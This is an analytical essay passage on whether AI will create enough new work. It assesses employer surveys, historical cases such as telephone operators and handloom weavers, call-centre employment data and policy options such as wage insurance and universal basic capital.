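The Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts that 170 million jobs will appear and 92 million will disappear between 2025 and 2030, a net gain of 78 million. It surveyed more than 1,000 employers, employing about 14 million workers, on how they expected the number of people in various roles to change. It then applied their answers to International Labour Organization figures for 1.2 billion formal jobs. So a group of mostly large companies, employing about 1% of these workers, supplied the growth rates for all of them.

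Nearly all of the 170 million new jobs are in existing occupations, because employers were answering questions about roles they could recognise. The largest increase is 35 million farmworkers, followed by delivery drivers, software developers, building workers and shop assistants. AI and information processing account for only 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones.

The Forum's earlier surveys give an idea of how stable such forecasts are:

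| Report | Period | Jobs created, millions | Jobs displaced, millions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2018–22 | 133 | 75 | +58 |
| 2020 | 2020–25 | 97 | 85 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2023–27 | 69 | 83 | −14 |
| 2025 | 2025–30 | 170 | 92 | +78 |

The surveys cover different sets of countries and jobs, which explains some of the variation. But the net figure changes sign twice in seven years, and it probably reflects employers' mood as much as anything they know about 2030. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) treats the Forum's projection as support for the view that AI will reallocate work rather than eliminate it. The projection is weak support because it records what employers expect.

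### What forecasters can say

Forecasters do better when they look for work that already exists somewhere. New occupations often split off from growing ones. Information security analysts entered the federal list of occupations in 2010, and O*NET added four "new and emerging" cybersecurity occupations in its 2019 edition. Job advertisements could reveal such splits earlier. Most American states copy the Bureau's method in their own projections, and *New Data Sources and Opportunities for Forecasting Labor Demand and Skills Mix* (2023) suggests that states use online advertisements to track the skills employers want in each region.

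The location of new work is also fairly predictable. Lin found that new work appears most in cities with many graduates and a wide variety of industries, so the next new occupation is more likely to appear in San Francisco or London than in a town with one large employer. The skills are roughly predictable, since new work has recently gone mostly to professionals, with a smaller share in personal and health services. These patterns don't identify the occupation, but they would help a government decide where to look for it.

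Conditional forecasts are also possible. The Bureau published high-growth and low-growth scenarios from its 1978–90 projections until the late 1990s. Rosenthal explains that it dropped them because few people used them, and some misread the gap between the two as a margin of error. Scenarios for AI would need to vary who does the new tasks, rather than growth. Suppose the labour share in the simple task model is 60%, and that over ten years machines take over a tenth of all tasks and firms invent an equal number of new ones. Without knowing what any of the tasks are, a forecaster can calculate that the labour share stays at 60% if people do all the new tasks, falls to 55% if they do half, and falls to 50% if machines do them all.

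### Scoring forecasts of work that does not exist

Lee (2026), in *Position*, proposes that machine-learning researchers treat AI's effect on labour as a prediction problem. Labour specialists would choose the targets, such as employment by occupation, wages and AI adoption. Teams would forecast them using common data and rules, and organisers would score the forecasts as the results came in. This would be an improvement, since hardly anyone went back to score the futurists' predictions, and it would expose forecasters who are confidently wrong.

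Lee's list of targets does not include new tasks. A contest on employment by occupation would use today's occupations, so a team that predicted a new one would get no credit for it. Lee acknowledges that machine-learning methods also learn from observed data and have trouble extrapolating beyond it.

Adding new occupations to the contest would not be enough, because the scoring could still barely penalise forecasters who miss them. Lee recommends rules such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. Take the earlier example of 500 possible occupations, each with a one-in-sixteen chance of appearing. A forecaster who gives each of them that chance can expect a score of about 0.059. One who rules them all out would miss about 31 new occupations on average,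 but can expect a score of about 0.063, which is only slightly worse. A logarithmic score would be harsher, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens.

Both scores also need somebody to list the 500 possibilities first. Forecasters could avoid this by predicting only a total, such as the share of workers in new job titles by 2036. Autor and colleagues' direct count shows how to measure that share, though the Census Bureau would have to update its index more often than it has since 2018. Alternatively, teams could submit descriptions of new jobs, and judges could compare them with the jobs that exist ten years later. The judges would have to count failures as well as successes, because otherwise a team could win by submitting the longest list.

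Lee also suggests simulating workers and firms with language models, and cites a simulation of 8.4 million people in New York that researchers checked against census and labour statistics. Such a model could show how people might react to a change that has never happened. Lee cautions that the simulated workers may reflect the language model's quirks. It is also unclear how a new occupation would appear unless the modeller let the simulated firms invent one, and those inventions would need to be scored in the same way as a futurist's predictions.

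These systems are hard to test on the past. A language model trained on recent text has seen mentions of web designers and social media managers in its training data, so if it were asked to forecast new occupations as if from 1990, its answer would partly repeat that data. A fair test would need a model trained on no text written after 1990.

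## The argument from human ingenuity

Forecasters have rarely named new occupations in advance, yet people have kept finding new kinds of work. Many economists and commentators expect the same to happen with AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines have been taking over human work for two centuries, and people have repeatedly forecast mass unemployment.
2. The forecasts failed, because people found new work that the forecasters had not thought of.
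3. AI is another case of the same kind.
4. So people will find new work this time too, even if nobody can name it yet.

It is unfair to ask defenders of this argument to name the new jobs, since nobody in 1900 could have named the jobs that came later. But the argument generalizes from past cases, so its strength depends on how many there are and how closely they resemble AI. Even if it is right that new work will appear, it doesn't show how soon that work will come, who can get it or what it pays, which a bookkeeping clerk who loses a job will want to know.

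### Keynes, Heilbroner and Leontief

The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), to describe people finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He called this a temporary phase. He predicted that within a century living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher and people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week.

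Acemoglu and Restrepo count Keynes among those who wrongly predicted mass unemployment, which is a little unfair, because he expected the long-run result to be leisure. His forecast of living standards was good, since British income per head has already risen more than fourfold. But he was badly wrong about hours, as most full-time employees still work more than twice as long as he expected. People spent their higher incomes mainly on more things, and producing those things gave other people work, which supports the argument from ingenuity.

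The economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote in 1965 that machines were gradually making "human labor itself" redundant. American payrolls grew from about 61 million jobs that year to 156 million in 2023. Population growth explains much of the increase, but the share of adults with jobs also rose, from about 56% to 60%.

In a 1983 interview, Wassily Leontief said he did not see how new industries could "employ everybody who wants a job". American payrolls have grown by about 70% since then. He also expected labour to become less important in production, and that forecast has been more accurate. Labour's share of American income has fallen by about a tenth since the early 2000s.

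### People and horses

Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then eliminated. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960.

In 1900, an observer could have used the argument from ingenuity to predict that there would still be plenty of work for horses. Railways had replaced stagecoaches, but horses were still needed to haul passengers and goods to and from the stations, and the number of American horses grew several times over between 1840 and 1900. Those sixty years of growth were no guide to what happened once motor vehicles could do nearly everything a horse did.

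Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply to Leontief depends on their model's assumption that people have an advantage in new tasks. When railways replaced stagecoaches and cranes replaced dock workers, firms hired people as engineers, machinists, repairmen, conductors and managers, jobs that horses could not have learned.

This explains well why machines did not replace people in the twentieth century as they replaced horses. It applies to AI only if machines don't also take the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that jobs can remain plentiful *if* people's advantage is large enough and new tasks keep coming. Otherwise their model can end in full automation, which they liken to a "horse equilibrium".

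People also differ from horses in that they can vote and can live on income from machines they own. This gives them a way to avoid poverty if machines take their work, but it is no reason to expect that they will keep their jobs.

### A defence from 2026

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) defends the argument with current figures in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*. He notes that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is close to its record high, although most Americans expect AI mainly to compete with workers. He finds it hard to name anything that could be hiding large job losses from AI, since tariffs and the Iran war should have hurt employment.

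Smith also gives examples of new tasks. Software engineers write less code themselves and spend more time deciding what AI should write, checking the result and fitting it into products. Others improve the AI systems or look for new uses for them. Software developers' share of American employment has been rising and is near its record high, even though raters scored programming as among the work most exposed to AI.

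These figures are good evidence that AI has not already caused mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about the next decade. Smith's measure covers people aged 25 to 54, so it leaves out almost all workers aged 22 to 25, the group in which the American payroll data mostly show the gap. The programmers' new tasks also depend on what AI still does badly. If AI gets good at checking its own code, for example, engineers could lose that task within a few years of gaining it.

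### How much the past record proves

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of induction. If something has happened in all *n* past cases and we have no other information, the chance that it will happen in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If we count steam, electricity and computers as three cases in which new work replaced old, the rule gives an 80% chance that this will happen again. If we instead count each year since 1800 as a case, the chance is over 99% for next year. The rule is crude, but the two results show that the apparent strength of the record depends heavily on what we count as a case. Hundreds of trades have been automated, but only a few technologies have changed most trades at once, and AI is probably one of them. An 80% chance is encouraging, but most people would take some precautions against a one-in-five chance of losing their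 livelihood.

Our failure to imagine the new jobs is very weak evidence against them, and defenders of the argument are wrong when they count it in their favour because people in 1900 failed too. We would expect to fail whether or not the jobs were coming. Suppose someone puts the chance of plentiful new work at 80%, and expects forecasters to fail to describe such work 95% of the time if it is coming and every time if it isn't. The forecasters' failure should then lower the estimate only to about 79%.

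#### Is AI like earlier machines?

Autor and Thompson reject two common reasons for thinking AI differs from earlier automation. The first is that AI does things only people could do before, but so did almost every machine that automated human work, including those that planted seeds and sewed clothes. The second is that earlier machines replaced unskilled work first, so workers could stay ahead by learning more, but the factories of the Industrial Revolution destroyed the value of skills that artisans had spent decades acquiring.

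They do think AI differs from earlier machines because it can learn rules from examples, whereas programmers had to write down the rules for those machines. An older diagnostic program built around ten variables would never discover that an eleventh mattered, while a machine-learning system could find it in the data. During the computer age, many workers moved into tasks that nobody could write rules for. If AI can learn those tasks too, workers who lose their jobs have fewer tasks to move into, and the computer age is a poor guide to what happens next.

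Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T took nearly a century to replace its telephone operators with switching technology developed in the 1880s. Much of the economy's adjustment took place while the old jobs still existed. AI does not need a new telephone exchange in every town, and two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using or trying generative AI less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Most of them had not yet seen productivity gains, though, so AI may still replace workers much more slowly than it spreads.

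### Whether new work comes fast enough

Autor and Thompson cite the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that British working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising after productivity began to surge in the Industrial Revolution. Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 37% while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled.

Factories destroyed the trade of the handloom weavers. Britain had roughly 240,000 of them around 1820 and only a few thousand by 1860. Those who feared for their trade were right, though predictions of permanent mass unemployment were wrong. Machines were probably not the only reason wages stagnated, since war, expensive food and a fast-growing population also held them down. But a weaver who was 25 in 1815 could easily have died before wages rose.

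How quickly Americans have moved into new kinds of work gives a rough idea of how many displaced workers new jobs could absorb. In 1950, 7.2% of workers held job titles that were new since 1930, or about 3.6% per decade. If AI displaced a tenth of all workers in ten years and people moved into new titles at the same rate, new work would absorb a little over a third of that number. The rest would need jobs in existing occupations. Most displaced workers have usually found such jobs, but doing so would be much harder if AI were shrinking many of those occupations at once.

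### Telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. After a city changed to dial telephones, callers could connect local calls themselves.

Similar cities switched to dial telephone service at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched before 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired from.

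The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80% almost immediately. Operators held only about 2% of this group's jobs, but turnover was high, so the change may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15% of women in some age groups.

#### The women who lost their jobs

Feigenbaum and Gross followed operators from one census to the next, ten years later, and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. By the second census, operators over 25 whose city had changed over were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Operators of any age from these cities who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Some moved to other cities.

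A 1933 government report covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had work elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or at private switchboards. The other 27, more than a third, had no recorded job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

#### The women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after the change to dial did much better. About 40% of them had jobs, and the change made no measurable difference to that percentage. The table shows how their jobs shifted between occupations.

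| Occupation | Change in share of young women's jobs, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty-parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 |
| Office-machine operators | +0.05 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 |

The changes for sales clerks and other office clerks are small enough that they could be due to chance. Secretarial work paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Restaurant work paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in it.

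Cheaper or better telephone service cannot explain the new jobs. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, and telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to it. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it rests partly on ruling out other explanations.

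This is probably the best evidence for the argument from ingenuity, because it shows new jobs appearing in the same places where machines had destroyed the old ones. But the estimate is not quite precise enough to rule out, at the 10% level, that young women's employment fell by the full number of operator jobs lost. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when employers had less reason to hire young women.

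Telephone operators were about as large a share of working women as cashiers or customer service workers are of the American workforce today. Restaurants and offices could absorb a group of that size because the new switches didn't automate serving food or typing.

### Call-centre workers

Customer service is a present-day counterpart of the switchboard. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Every year-on-year comparison from 2009 showed growth until the most recent eight quarters, which all showed declines.

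The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. This divergence is better evidence of an effect of AI than the fall alone, since a general slowdown would have affected both kinds of work.

People who leave call centres in those countries rarely move into the jobs that are growing. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half move into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who left by choice, and without a comparison with earlier years it is hard to tell how much AI has worsened their prospects. But they show that growth in better-paid office work nearby is not enough to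 bring most call-centre workers into it.

Other evidence is more hopeful. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though entry-level openings are a problem. AI may be helping by making it easier to serve customers in another language. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when it is easier to trade language. The two sets of figures are compatible, since the Philippine industry includes much more than call centres and could gain work that richer countries lose.

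### Whether new work pays

New work can keep people employed without keeping up their pay. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, reports what happened to the real weekly earnings of American men in full-time, year-round work between 1979 and 2017:

| Education | Change in real weekly earnings |
|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | −25% |
| High school only | −21% |
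| Some college | −10% |
| Four-year degree | +12% |
| Postgraduate degree | +43% |

Women's earnings rose at every level of education, though only slightly for the least educated. Autor thinks technology partly caused the fall in less-educated men's pay, along with weaker unions, lower real minimum wages and globalisation.

Over the same period, total employment grew by tens of millions and the Census Bureau added thousands of job titles. So the forecast of mass unemployment was wrong, but a man without a degree could reasonably say that the reassurance was wrong too, because the new work went disproportionately to other people. Autor and colleagues find that workers in new job titles are younger and better educated than others, even within the same detailed occupation and industry.

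### The lump of expertise

Autor and Thompson think some pessimists about AI commit what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", a new version of the lump of labour fallacy. These pessimists believe there is only so much new expertise for people to master, so people will have nothing left to be expert in once machines have mastered it. Autor and Thompson point out that economists who study science usually have the opposite worry, that researchers take longer and longer to reach the frontier of their field because there is so much to learn.

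People are not about to run out of things to learn, but the growing burden of knowledge is also a reason to worry. If people need more years of training to become useful in a new field while machines learn it in months, more new expertise may not mean more work for people. Expertise also earns money only if it is scarce and somebody needs it.

Autor and Thompson warn that demand for new expertise may appear too slowly, or be too hard for displaced workers to meet, to make up for the losses. They doubt, for example, that radiologists will become AI researchers if AI surpasses them at diagnosis. Their position is much more cautious than the argument from ingenuity, although it starts from the same confidence that people will find new things to do.

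### Acting without a forecast

A government cannot wait until it knows which view is right, because some precautions take decades to work. Autor declines to forecast, because he thinks a forecast makes the future look like "a fate to be divined" rather than something people make. He prefers to ask how voters, firms and researchers can shape what AI does.

This is a good reason to reject fatalism, but shaping technology also takes some foresight, because anyone who wants AI to create good jobs has to judge which kinds of AI will. Autor and Thompson admit that the means of bringing about new tasks are "more elusive" than the need for them.

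#### Steering research

Acemoglu wants governments to steer research towards new tasks for people. One reason, from his 2016 paper with Restrepo, is that firms automate too much if wages are higher than the value of what workers could produce elsewhere. Suppose a clerk earns $24 an hour and could produce only $15 an hour in the next best job. A machine that does the clerk's work for $20 an hour saves the firm $4. But the economy spends $20 on the machine to free a worker who then produces $15, so it loses $5. Firms have no reason to take this loss into account. Proposed remedies include changes to the tax code, stricter antitrust enforcement and public investment in AI for healthcare and education.

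Officials would have to tell the two kinds of invention apart in advance, which is difficult because the same patent can create work for one occupation and automate another. Smith objects that Acemoglu and other critics too readily assume that the new tasks AI creates will be harmful, such as spreading misinformation. If firms are already creating plenty of useful tasks, there is less need to steer them. Despite both objections, there is still a case for spending some public money on tools that help nurses or electricians do more, since these would be useful even if they created few new tasks.

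#### Watching and responding

GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends collecting frequent data on AI use, tracking how people move between jobs and preparing measures governments could introduce quickly. This approach doesn't require a forecast, but like the forecasts it is biased towards losses, because payroll records show them within months, whereas the Census index can take decades to include new work. A government that relied on such data might overreact to a shift that was already correcting itself, though that seems less dangerous than reacting too late.

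Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven, so governments should prefer targeted, adaptive measures to sweeping ones. Targeted measures spend less on people who don't need help. They work best when officials can see who has lost out, which is easier when a call centre closes than when a graduate can't find a job.

Wage insurance is a targeted measure with evidence behind it. Autor and Thompson report that displaced American workers who qualified for it earned about $18,000 more over four years than similar workers who did not, not counting the insurance payments. The government recovered the cost by spending less on unemployment benefits and collecting more tax. However, the insurance pays only people who find another job, so it would do little if there were few jobs to find.

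#### Universal basic capital

Autor and Thompson's main precaution against that future is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share in productive assets from birth. They prefer it to a universal basic income because people would own their share, whereas a tax-funded income depends on continued political support.

Owning capital works as a hedge because capital's share of income rises when labour's share falls. Suppose everyone owned an equal share of the capital, and AI cut labour's share of income from 60% to 40%. The average person would lose a third of their pay but receive 50% more from capital, and the two changes would cancel out. If AI left wages intact, people would still have some savings.

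Giving every newborn enough capital to replace a wage would be very expensive. If a government gave each newborn $10,000 and the money grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $70,000 after 40 years and yield about $3,500 a year. A bookkeeping clerk earns about $50,000. Replacing that wage would take a gift of about $142,000 per child, or roughly $500 billion a year for the 3.6 million children born annually in the United States. Returns might be much higher if AI made capital more productive, but nobody can count on that.

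The other problem is that ownership would take decades to spread, as Autor and Thompson accept. A scheme for newborns that began in 2027 would cover nobody over 23 in 2050. They therefore want governments to start experimenting now. Covering adults as well would be faster but would cost far more. They also say that the shares should carry voting rights and that governments should prevent rich buyers from quickly acquiring them. This restriction would protect the hedge, but it would also stop a family in trouble from selling its stake when it most needed the money.

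Autor and Thompson acknowledge that such hedges would not help most of the world's workers. American children might one day own part of the companies that build AI, but a call-centre worker in Manila who could lose their job to the same systems would not.
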